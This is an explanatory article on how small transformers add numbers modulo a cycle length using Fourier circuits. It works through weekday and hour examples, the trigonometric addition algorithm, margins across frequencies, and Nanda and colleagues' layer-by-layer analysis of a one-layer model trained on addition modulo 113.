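# Fourier circuits for cyclic counting in transformers

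## Cyclic quantities, waves and the parts of a transformer

Finding the day that falls five days after Thursday is a problem in modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a number p, called the modulus. For quantities that repeat in a cycle, p is the length of the cycle, which is 7 for weekdays, 12 for months and 24 for hours. If the days from Monday to Sunday are numbered 0 to 6, Thursday is 3, and 3 + 5 = 8. Dividing 8 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer is Tuesday. Mathematicians write this sum as 3 + 5 ≡ 1 (mod 7).

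Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, can learn such sums from examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. They worked out its method by studying its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and answer. The network had learned to place each number on several circles and to add by rotating. The weights and activations that carry out this computation form a Fourier circuit, named after Fourier analysis, the branch of mathematics that breaks a signal into waves.

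### Numbers as angles

A clock adds hours by rotation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours. Each hour takes up 30° of the dial, so the meeting ends at 300° + 90° = 390°. This is one full turn plus 30°, so the hand points to 1. A full turn brings the hand back to the same position, so there is no need to subtract 12.

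For weekdays, each step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. Thursday is at 154.3°, and adding five days is a turn of 257.1°. The total of 411.4° is a full turn plus 51.4°, which is the angle for Tuesday. A network works with lists of numbers, so it needs coordinates for these angles. On a circle of radius 1, the point at angle θ has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), so Thursday is (−0.90, 0.43) and Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78).

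The days can also go round the circle more than once a week. The frequency k is the number of turns per cycle, so at k = 2 each day is a step of 102.9°. In general, for a cycle of length p, the number n sits at an angle of 2πkn/p radians, where 2π is a full turn.

| Day | n | Angle at k = 1 | Cosine | Sine | Angle at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0° |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 | 102.9° |
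| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 | 205.7° |
| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 | 308.6° |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 | 51.4° |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 | 154.3° |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 | 257.1° |

Rotation still works at k = 2. Thursday is at 308.6°, and adding five steps of 102.9° gives 822.9°, which is two full turns plus 102.9°, so the answer is Tuesday again. Different days now lie close together, with Friday between Monday and Tuesday. A network that uses several frequencies at once can combine these arrangements to single out one answer.

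The values in the cosine column fall and rise again as a wave. The period T is the number of steps the wave takes to repeat, and T = p/k, so the wave at k = 1 repeats every 7 days and the wave at k = 2 every 3.5 days. The phase is the angle at which a wave starts. A sine wave is a cosine wave shifted by a quarter turn. Adding a cosine and a sine of the same frequency in the right proportions gives a wave of any phase, which is why two directions in a network's activations are enough to represent a number's position on a circle. A Fourier feature is a pair of directions that carry the cosine and the sine at one frequency.

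Only about half of the frequencies are distinct. At p = 7, for example, the circle for k = 5 is the circle for k = 2 run backwards, so there are three distinct frequencies. At p = 113 there are 56.

### The discrete Fourier transform

Suppose someone records one activation of a network for each of the seven days of the week. The resulting list of seven values may look like noise. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites the list as the sum of a constant, equal to the average, and three waves, one at each distinct frequency, each with its own height and phase. The average is one number and each wave needs two, so the transform also produces seven numbers. Adding the constant and the waves together gives back the original list exactly.

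We can measure how much of the list follows the wave at frequency k by multiplying the list entry by entry with a cosine wave of that frequency and adding up the products, then doing the same with a sine wave. If the list rises and falls in step with one of the two waves, most of the products are positive and the sum is large. If it follows neither, the positive and negative products cancel.

A list that is 1 for Thursday and 0 for every other day requires all three waves at equal height, while a list that is itself a wave at k = 2 requires only that wave. The transform can therefore distinguish a network that treats every number as a separate item from one that has arranged its numbers on circles. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the table in which their network stores a vector for each of its 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a non-negligible size.

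### The parts of a transformer

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied takes three tokens as input, "a b =", and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. A token is a piece of text that the model handles as one unit, here a number or the equals sign. The embedding is the table that turns each token into a vector, which in this model is a list of 128 numbers. The model adds another learned vector to mark the token's position.

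That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is a plain sum:

residual stream = embedding + attention outputs so far + MLP outputs so far

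Because the parts only add to the stream, a researcher can ask how much each one contributed. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Different directions can hold different information, so one pair might hold a weekday's place on a circle while others hold the sentence's grammar.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights for that position and every earlier one, which are never negative and add up to 1. It takes the weighted average of what those positions hold, applies a fixed linear map, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In "a b =", the two numbers start at separate positions, and the heads have to bring both to the equals sign before the model can add them. The small model has four heads in a single layer.

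Each MLP neuron works at one position at a time, where it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a nonlinear function. It then multiplies its own output vector by the result and adds it to the stream. The small model has 512 of these neurons, and their nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The nonlinear function is important for adding angles on a circle because the coordinates of the sum involve products of the two angles' coordinates, which weighted sums alone cannot produce.

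The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every possible answer. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the probabilities. The model's answer is the number with the highest logit.

Large language models have the same kinds of parts, but far more of them. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers (Elhage et al.), while the small model for modular addition has one.

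The model learns the circles during training, starting from random weights. In each round, gradient descent measures the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. Nanda and colleagues trained for 40,000 rounds on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. A weight stays large only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the shrinking, so weight decay favours solutions that need less total weight.

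### Finding a pattern and showing that the model uses it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Work on cyclic addition often uses three of its tools.

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as the weekday it mentions. It can only take weighted sums of the activations, so if it predicts well, the information is present and easy to extract.

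Ablation means removing a component or a direction and measuring how the output gets worse. The crudest method sets the activations to zero. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider it slightly more principled to replace them with their average over many inputs, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, researchers can save the activations from a run on "five days after Thursday", then run the model on "five days after Friday" and overwrite one component's activations with the saved values. If the answer shifts from Wednesday towards Tuesday, that component carries information about the starting day. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, describes it as using two prompts and three runs, because the second prompt is also run without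 patching for comparison.

Probes and Fourier transforms find patterns. Ablation and patching intervene in the computation, so they can show that the output depends on a pattern. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) orders methods from correlational to causal evidence. Much of the disagreement about circles in large models is about where a given result falls in that order.

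A wave in the embedding is weak evidence by itself. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in models trained on ordinary text and found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model. The counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same waves. Writers' fondness for round numbers would be enough to produce them. The researchers also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, on the same 10 billion tokens. A linear probe for a number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10) scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A linear probe on the LSTM's embeddings scored at chance, although they had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer's.

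If we sort the numbers into ten groups by last digit, the Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics (the shorter waves that also repeat every ten steps) measures how far apart the group averages are. But if the numbers within each group are scattered widely enough in the same directions, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them. Fu and colleagues prove that a probe needs some Fourier power to succeed, but that no amount guarantees success.

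A successful probe is better evidence, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, points out that researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model's own predictions involve the property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this by splitting activations into many features. Ablating the features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output substantially more often than ablating equally many features that only the probe relied on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probes should only generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to confirm.

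Interventions can also miss components that matter. Patching only traces what differs between the two prompts, so a pair that differs only in the starting day doesn't reveal the components that handle "five". A component can also matter even if removing it changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. In one case they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the ablated part's contribution. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one that makes the answer wrong.

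The small model for addition modulo 113 passes the harder test. Nanda and colleagues found that later parts of the network made significant use of only five of the six frequencies visible in the embedding, the key frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Fu and colleagues list this work among studies that inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra, an inference they call unreliable. The criticism is fair when a spectrum is the only evidence, but Nanda and colleagues also had the results of removing frequencies, and they themselves labelled the periodic patterns "suggestive evidence".

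Knowing that a model uses a circle is not enough to determine which computation it performs with it. Zhong and colleagues trained two small networks that both arranged their numbers on circles but combined them in different ways. This leaves two questions: how gradient descent, starting from random weights, produces a Fourier circuit in a small model, and whether a large language model that represents weekdays and months on circles contains the same circuit or computes with them in another way.

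## How several frequencies single out one answer

Fourier circuits use a trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues call Fourier multiplication. It starts from the cosine and sine of each input, combines them into the cosine and sine of the sum, and then scores every possible answer.

### From two angles to their sum

For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p, so that the number n sits at the angle wn. The algorithm must use cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) to compute the coordinates of the point at angle w(a + b), which is the point for a rotated by wb.

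The effect of a turn on any point follows from its effect on two unit steps, one to the right and one up. A turn through wb takes the step to the right, (1, 0), to (cos(wb), sin(wb)), and the step up, (0, 1), to (−sin(wb), cos(wb)). The point for a lies cos(wa) steps to the right and sin(wa) steps up. After the turn it lies cos(wa) of the first new step and sin(wa) of the second from the centre, and adding up the coordinates gives:

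cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For "five days after Thursday" at k = 1, Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43) and a step of five days is at (−0.22, −0.97). The first formula gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, and the second gives (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78. These are the coordinates of Tuesday.

### Scoring every candidate

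A point on a circle is not yet an answer. For each candidate c, the algorithm measures how closely the point for c lines up with the point for the sum, by taking the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so a network can store them as weights in its final layers. The score is then a weighted sum of the two coordinates from the previous step, which the network can compute without multiplying activations together again.

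A cosine reaches its maximum, 1, only at a whole number of turns. The right answer always meets this condition, because a + b − c is then 0 or p. No other candidate does if p is prime, because p would have to divide k(a + b − c), and since k is smaller than p, it would have to divide a + b − c. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, state this as an identity: for a prime p and any frequency k from 1 to p − 1, the c with the highest cosine is the remainder of a + b after division by p. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, start from the same identity and extend the analysis to sums of more than two numbers.

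One frequency is enough if the arithmetic is exact, but on long cycles the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong one. This difference in scores is the logit margin, and Morwani and colleagues define a dataset's margin as the smallest margin on any of its examples. Here every example has the same margin, because the score depends only on how far c is from a + b. With a single frequency that shares no factor with p, the closest wrong candidates are 1/p of a turn away, so the margin is 1 − cos(2π/p). For long cycles this is close to 2π²/p², so doubling the length of the cycle cuts the margin to about a quarter.

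A network could multiply all its scores by a large constant and so turn any positive margin into a confident answer. That takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The alternative is to add up the scores from several frequencies, with wₖ = 2πk/p for each frequency k in use:

score(c) = sum over k of cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Every wave peaks at the right answer, so the score there equals the number of frequencies. At a wrong answer, the waves are at different points in their cycles and partly cancel.

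### The seven weekdays

The table shows the scores for "five days after Thursday".

| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **Tuesday** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| Wednesday | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Thursday | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| Friday | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
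| Saturday | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| Sunday | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

At k = 1, Monday and Wednesday, the days next to Tuesday, come second with 0.62, a margin of about 0.38. At k = 2 the margin is the same, but Friday and Saturday come second because they are Tuesday's neighbours on that circle. Adding the two columns raises the margin to 1.6, because the days that come second at each frequency score low at the other. Adding the third frequency raises it to 3.5.

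If a network used these scores directly as its logits, frequency 1 alone would give Tuesday a probability of 31%, frequencies 1 and 2 together 59%, and all three 85%. To reach 85% with frequency 1 alone, the network would have to make that wave about 6.4 times as high, which is more than twice the combined height of the three original waves.

All the wrong days tie at −0.50 in the last column, and the same tie occurs for every odd p. A wrong candidate's angles at the frequencies from 0 to p − 1 are spread evenly round the circle, so their cosines add up to zero. Frequency 0 contributes 1, and the other frequencies come in pairs, k and p − k, with equal cosines. The cosines of one member from each pair therefore add up to −1/2. The right answer scores (p − 1)/2, so the margin with all frequencies is p/2, which is 3.5 for the week.

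The full set of waves adds up to an indicator function, which is high for one number and equally low for all the others. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that a two-layer network can approximate this function when its neurons cover every frequency evenly and have balanced phases. Unlike the exact function, their network also raises the candidates 2a and 2b (mod p) above the rest, by half as much as the right answer, because it squares the sum of its inputs. The right answer still scores highest, and larger weights can bring its probability as close to 1 as required. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) takes a similar approach for networks with ReLU neurons. It proves that three idealised designs almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit, because the contributions to the right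 answer stay in phase at every frequency while those to wrong answers largely cancel.

### The 24 hours, and frequencies that share a factor with the cycle

Five hours after 22:00 is 3:00. At frequency 1, each hour is a 15° step, so 3:00 scores cos 0° = 1, while 2:00 and 4:00 each score cos 15° = 0.966, a margin of only 0.034.

Frequency 5 makes each hour a step of 75°. On that circle the neighbours of 3:00 are 8:00 and 22:00, since five steps of 75° come to 375°, one full turn plus 15°. The hours 2:00 and 4:00 score only 0.26. Adding the scores from the two frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and 1.225 for the next-highest hours, 2:00, 4:00, 8:00 and 22:00. The margin of about 0.775 is more than twenty times the margin from frequency 1 alone.

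The margin depends on the choice of the second frequency. Frequency 11 advances 165° per hour, so it places 2:00 and 4:00 almost opposite 3:00, but it separates 1:00 and 5:00 from 3:00 poorly. Two steps of 165° make 330°, just 30° short of a full turn, and these hours are also only 30° from 3:00 at frequency 1. Each therefore scores 1.73 in total, compared with 2 for 3:00, which leaves a margin of 0.27.

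Unlike 7, the number 24 is not prime, and many of its frequencies share a factor greater than 1 with it. Frequency 12 turns half a circle per hour, which puts all the even hours at one point and all the odd hours at the opposite point, so it distinguishes only odd from even hours. At frequency 8 each hour is a third of a turn, so the position gives only the hour modulo 3. In general, if g is the largest common factor of the frequency k and the modulus p, the positions repeat after p/g steps, and g candidates tie for the highest score.

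| Frequency | Positions repeat every | Hours tied for the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 7, 11 | 24 hours | 1 |
| 2, 10 | 12 hours | 2 |
| 3, 9 | 8 hours | 3 |
| 4 | 6 hours | 4 |
| 6 | 4 hours | 6 |
| 8 | 3 hours | 8 |
| 12 | 2 hours | 12 |

Two frequencies that each leave several hours tied can still identify the hour together. Frequency 3 encodes the hour modulo 8. For 22 + 5, the remainders are 6 and 5, which add up to 3 modulo 8, so the answer must be 3:00, 11:00 or 19:00. Frequency 8 encodes the hour modulo 3. The remainders are now 1 and 2, which add up to 0 modulo 3, so the answer must be a multiple of 3. Only 3:00 meets both conditions. By the Chinese remainder theorem, if two numbers share no factor greater than 1, the remainders after division by each of them determine the remainder after division by their product, which here is 8 × 3 = 24.

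Frequencies 8 and 12 fail this test. Frequency 8 gives the hour modulo 3, and frequency 12 gives it modulo 2. Together they give the hour only modulo 6, so four hours share the top score. A set of frequencies identifies every number in a cycle exactly when no whole number larger than 1 divides p and every frequency in the set.

Frequencies that single out the correct hour may still do so by a small margin. With frequencies 3 and 8, the correct hour, 3:00, scores 2, and the next highest, 12:00 and 18:00, score 1.71 each. Both differ from 3:00 by a multiple of 3 hours, so they score 1 at frequency 8, and they are 45° away at frequency 3, where they score 0.71. The margin is therefore 0.29, compared with 0.775 for frequencies 1 and 5.

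The theorem also offers a way to think about frequencies that share no factor with the cycle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes what networks learn as an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the answer is the number in all the groups. In the example of 22:00 plus five hours, the group for frequency 1 is 2:00, 3:00 and 4:00, the group for frequency 5 is 3:00, 8:00 and 22:00, and only 3:00 is in both.

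The researchers had expected networks to use the exact theorem wherever the modulus has factors. When they trained 5,000 networks to add modulo 66, frequencies that share a factor with 66 appeared more often than others. But networks often learned just one such frequency alongside several that share no factor with 66, and the neurons for the two kinds did not differ meaningfully. The exact remainders seem to be a special case that networks use when available but don't depend on.

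### Why a long cycle needs only a few frequencies

A cycle of length p has p/2 distinct frequencies, rounded down. In this table, the margin for one frequency applies when that frequency shares no factor with p, and the last column applies when all the waves have height 1.

| Cycle | p | Distinct frequencies | Margin with one | Margin with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 3 | 0.38 | 3.5 |
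| Months | 12 | 6 | 0.13 | 6 |
| Hours | 24 | 12 | 0.034 | 12 |
| Nanda and colleagues' task | 113 | 56 | 0.0015 | 56.5 |

Each extra frequency takes up two dimensions of the residual stream and requires neurons to multiply the waves. For an even p, the highest frequency needs only one dimension, because its sine is zero at every whole number. All three weekday frequencies (p = 7) fit into six dimensions, so a network gains little by leaving any out, whereas the full set for p = 113 takes 112 dimensions.

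Morwani and colleagues calculated which network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons gets the widest margin between the right answer and the wrong ones, for a given total size of weights. With at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113, the widest margin requires every frequency, and each neuron handles exactly one. For longer sums, the number of neurons that Li and colleagues showed to be sufficient quadruples with each additional number in the sum, though they note that fewer may be enough. Similarly, He and colleagues found by experiment that, with a fixed number of neurons, spreading them over all the frequencies gave a wider margin than concentrating them on a few.

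Yet the small transformer for addition modulo 113 relies on only five key frequencies out of 56. Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, since its 512 neurons and 128 dimensions exceed both numbers above. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer learn all the frequencies when they receive each number as a separate input, without a learned embedding. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cuts the number of frequencies to a handful, and they call the reason for this an open question.

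The mathematics explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. At frequency 14, a candidate 8 places away from the right answer scores almost as high as the right answer itself, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full cycle of 113, which gives a cosine of 0.998. The same candidate scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so its total over the two waves is about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer. A candidate 16 places away scores high at both frequencies, with 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.961 at frequency 35, but drops to −0.65 at frequency 52. (Nanda and colleagues, who give these examples, print −0.56.) If all five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, have equal height, the candidate 16 places away is still the highest-scoring wrong answer, but it scores 2.6 against 5 for the right answer. This margin of 2.4 is more than a thousand times the margin from a single frequency.

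A rough count shows why this works for large p in general. At a randomly chosen frequency, a wrong candidate lands at a roughly random point on the circle, so the chance that its cosine is above 0.5 is about one in three. The chance that this happens at all five of five such frequencies is about 1 in 243. When p = 113, a wrong candidate can lie at 56 different distances from the correct answer, so most sets of five frequencies leave no wrong candidate that scores above 0.5 on all of them. Each further frequency divides the chance by about three, while the number of wrong candidates grows in proportion to p, so the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p.

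McCracken and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. They assume that a network picks m frequencies at random and gives them equal height. For the margin to exceed δm with probability ρ, they require

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With ρ = 1/2 and δ ≈ 0.156, this reduces to m > ln p. For p = 113 that means five frequencies, and for p = 1,000 it means seven. The agreement with the small transformer's five is suggestive, but other values of ρ and δ give other numbers, and the researchers say it isn't clear which values fit real networks best. Although they present the result as a theorem, its proof replaces the cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak, and their appendix describes the argument as a heuristic.

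The logarithmic growth itself has better support. In networks trained on cycles of very different lengths, up to 4,999, including primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors, the number of learned frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. Networks that relied on a single frequency were rare and appeared only at the edge of the range of training settings tested.

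## What the small transformer computes at each layer

Most later research on cyclic addition in neural networks builds on one trained model, the one-layer transformer in which Nanda and colleagues found Fourier multiplication. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended their analysis to other group operations, which include composing rotations and composing rearrangements. The one-layer transformer is unusually easy to interpret. It has no layer normalisation, the rescaling step that most transformers apply before each layer, so its residual stream stays a plain sum throughout.

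The sum 50 + 80 can serve as an example. It comes to 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 after division by 113.

### The embedding

The six frequencies that stand out in the embedding matrix are 14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A random matrix would have components of roughly the same size at all 56 frequencies. Later layers make little use of frequency 31, so the other five are the key frequencies.

Each frequency takes up a plane in the 128-dimensional space. If C and S are the two vectors that carry the cosine and the sine, the position of the number n in that plane is:

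C cos(wn) + S sin(wn)

The 113 positions lie on a circle if C and S are perpendicular and equally long, and on an ellipse otherwise. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) reexamined the released weights in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* and found that the long axis is at most 3% longer than the short one at the five key frequencies, so all five shapes are almost perfect circles.

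On the circle for frequency 14, the number 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. On the circle for frequency 35, they are at 175.2° and 280.4°.

### The attention heads

At the equals sign, each head divides its attention among the two numbers and the equals sign itself. The equals sign receives 0.1% to 0.4% on average, and removing that share does not affect performance, so each head effectively gives weight A to the first number and 1 − A to the second.

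The weight comes from a score that the head assigns to each number. The difference between the two scores goes through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the result is A. In all four heads the scores follow a single wave, which explains between 92% and 99% of their variance. (This percentage is the share of the variation that a formula reproduces, so 100% would be a perfect fit.) The differences run from about −5 to 5, a range over which a sigmoid bends noticeably. Yet a straight line explains 97.5% of the variance in the sigmoid's output, and when Nanda and colleagues put the line in the sigmoid's place, the test loss fell slightly. This gives a simple formula for the weight on the first number:

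A ≈ 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

| Head | Frequency | α | β | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 42 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 98.5% |
| 2 | 52 | 0.29 | −0.05 | 99.1% |
| 3 | 42 | −0.26 | 0.04 | 97.9% |

For 50 + 80, the formula for head 0 gives a weight of 0.66 on 50 and 0.34 on 80. For 80 + 50, it gives 50 the same 0.66, because swapping a and b reverses the sign of both brackets. The head's output therefore doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, which suits addition.

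A weighted average looks like a poor tool for multiplication, but here the weights themselves depend on the inputs. If v(n) is the vector that the head passes on for the number n, its output is:

A v(a) + (1 − A) v(b) = ½(v(a) + v(b)) + (A − ½)(v(a) − v(b))

The last term multiplies one function of a and b by another. Suppose A − ½ is α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) and one coordinate of v(n) is sin(wn). Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and the two that mix a with b are

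−α(sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)) = −α sin(w(a + b))

which is the sine of the sum, up to a constant factor. Heads 0 and 2 are set up to do this. The vectors they pass on consist almost entirely of cosines and sines at the frequency of their own attention weights, 35 for head 0 and 52 for head 2.

The attention waves of heads 1 and 3 are almost exact opposites, so when head 1 gives the first number a weight of 0.7, head 3 gives it about 0.3. Both heads pass on nearly the same vectors, which contain all five key frequencies, so adding their outputs cancels the products and leaves the simpler sum v(a) + v(b). Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the model uses these two heads to enlarge its circles again.

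Attention therefore supplies products mainly at frequencies 35 and 52. At 14, 41 and 42, the neurons have to create them.

The attention heads are essential because only they carry information from the two numbers to the equals sign. Setting their output to zero raises the loss to 24.3. A model that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.7, the natural logarithm of 113. With the heads zeroed, the model does worse than that because it assigns high probability to the same answer for every sum.

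### The neurons

A neuron's activations over all possible sums form a 113 by 113 table, with a row for each a and a column for each b. Nanda and colleagues found that these tables are periodic in both directions. The table for neuron 0, for example, repeats at frequency 42.

They then tried to fit each neuron's table with a polynomial of degree 2 at a single frequency w. This polynomial is a weighted sum of a constant, the waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and products of two of these waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), it explains more than 85% of the variance. A formula with so few coefficients could not fit 12,769 arbitrary values nearly as well.

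It's less obvious how a ReLU can produce a product. The bend at zero is what matters, because it makes the ReLU behave a little like a square. Between −1 and 1, the quadratic that comes closest to it is about

0.09 + 0.5x + 0.47x²

If a neuron's input is x = ½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)), then x² contains the term ½ cos(wa) cos(wb), and the neuron's output contains about a quarter of the product cos(wa) cos(wb). The output also contains other terms, such as the single waves and their squares, which the next matrix has to cancel.

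Nanda and colleagues grouped the 433 neurons by the frequency of their activations and looked at the weights that connect each group to the 113 logits. The output weights of the 44 neurons in the frequency 14 group consist almost entirely of a cosine and a sine at frequency 14. The other groups have the same structure at their own frequencies. The MLP thus consists largely of five small networks side by side, one for each circle. The architecture does not require this separation, since every neuron can take input from every direction of the residual stream and could have mixed several frequencies.

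### From neurons to logits

Two matrices, the MLP's output matrix and the unembedding matrix, connect the neurons to the logits. The residual stream also carries the attention output past the MLP, but removing this path leaves accuracy unchanged and raises the loss only from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. Nanda and colleagues therefore multiplied the two matrices and studied the product, which they call the neuron-logit map. It has 113 rows, one per candidate answer, and 512 columns, one per neuron.

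A matrix of that shape can combine up to 113 independent patterns, but this one uses ten, which are a cosine and a sine over the candidates at each of the five key frequencies. The sum of the ten patterns differs from the full matrix by less than 0.55% of its size.

Each pattern comes with a list of 512 weights, one for every neuron. The weighted sum of the neurons determines how strongly the pattern appears in the logits. If the model uses Fourier multiplication, the sum that goes with cos(wc) should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)), and the sum that goes with sin(wc) a multiple of sin(w(a + b)). The addition formulas build each of these from two products, whose coefficients must be equal in size. The measured coefficients come close (cos·cos stands for cos(wa) cos(wb), and so on):

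| Frequency | cos·cos | sin·sin | Variance explained (cosine) | sin·cos | cos·sin | Variance explained (sine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6 | −43.6 | 93.2% | 44.1 | 44.1 | 93.5% |
| 35 | 40.7 | −43.6 | 96.8% | 41.8 | 41.8 | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 | −44.8 | 97.0% | 44.5 | 44.5 | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6 | −68.5 | 96.4% | 67.8 | 67.8 | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5 | −65.5 | 97.4% | 64.5 | 64.5 | 98.2% |

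The percentages give the variance that a single term, a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), explains on its own.

For 50 + 80 at frequency 14, cos(wa) cos(wb) is 0.289 and sin(wa) sin(wb) is −0.496, so the coefficients in the table give a cosine sum of 34.5. The sine sum is 27.3. The point (34.5, 27.3) is at an angle of 38.3°, and the correct answer, 17, is at 38.2°. Neighbouring positions are 3.2° apart, so the unequal coefficients shift the result by only a small fraction of a step.

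The waves at key frequencies 42 and 52 have about one and a half times the amplitude of those at the other three, so they contribute more.

The logits match the last step of the algorithm. There are about 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of a, b and c, and a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five key frequencies explains 95% of their variance with only five adjustable weights.

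### Replacing and removing parts

An approximation can fit a network closely and still leave out the part that produces the right answers. To check for this, Nanda and colleagues substituted their approximations into the running model, or deleted what the approximations describe, and measured the loss.

| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
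| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the neuron-logit map reads | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with five cosine waves | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The model's success depends on ten directions in the 512-dimensional space of neuron activity. Removing these ten makes the model worse than uniform guessing, and removing all the others halves its loss. In the logits, the key frequencies account for 40 of the 12,769 components of a two-dimensional Fourier transform over a and b.

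These improvements don't change any answers, because at a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ the model already gives the right answer a typical probability of 99.99998%. They do show that the discarded parts contributed nothing useful and probably added a little noise. The low baseline also makes the loss a very sensitive measure. For example, removing the bypass around the MLP almost quadruples the loss without causing any mistakes.

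### Other training runs and another operation

Nanda and colleagues trained four more models with the same architecture and data but different random seeds, which set the starting weights. All four learned the same algorithm on different circles.

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main model | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

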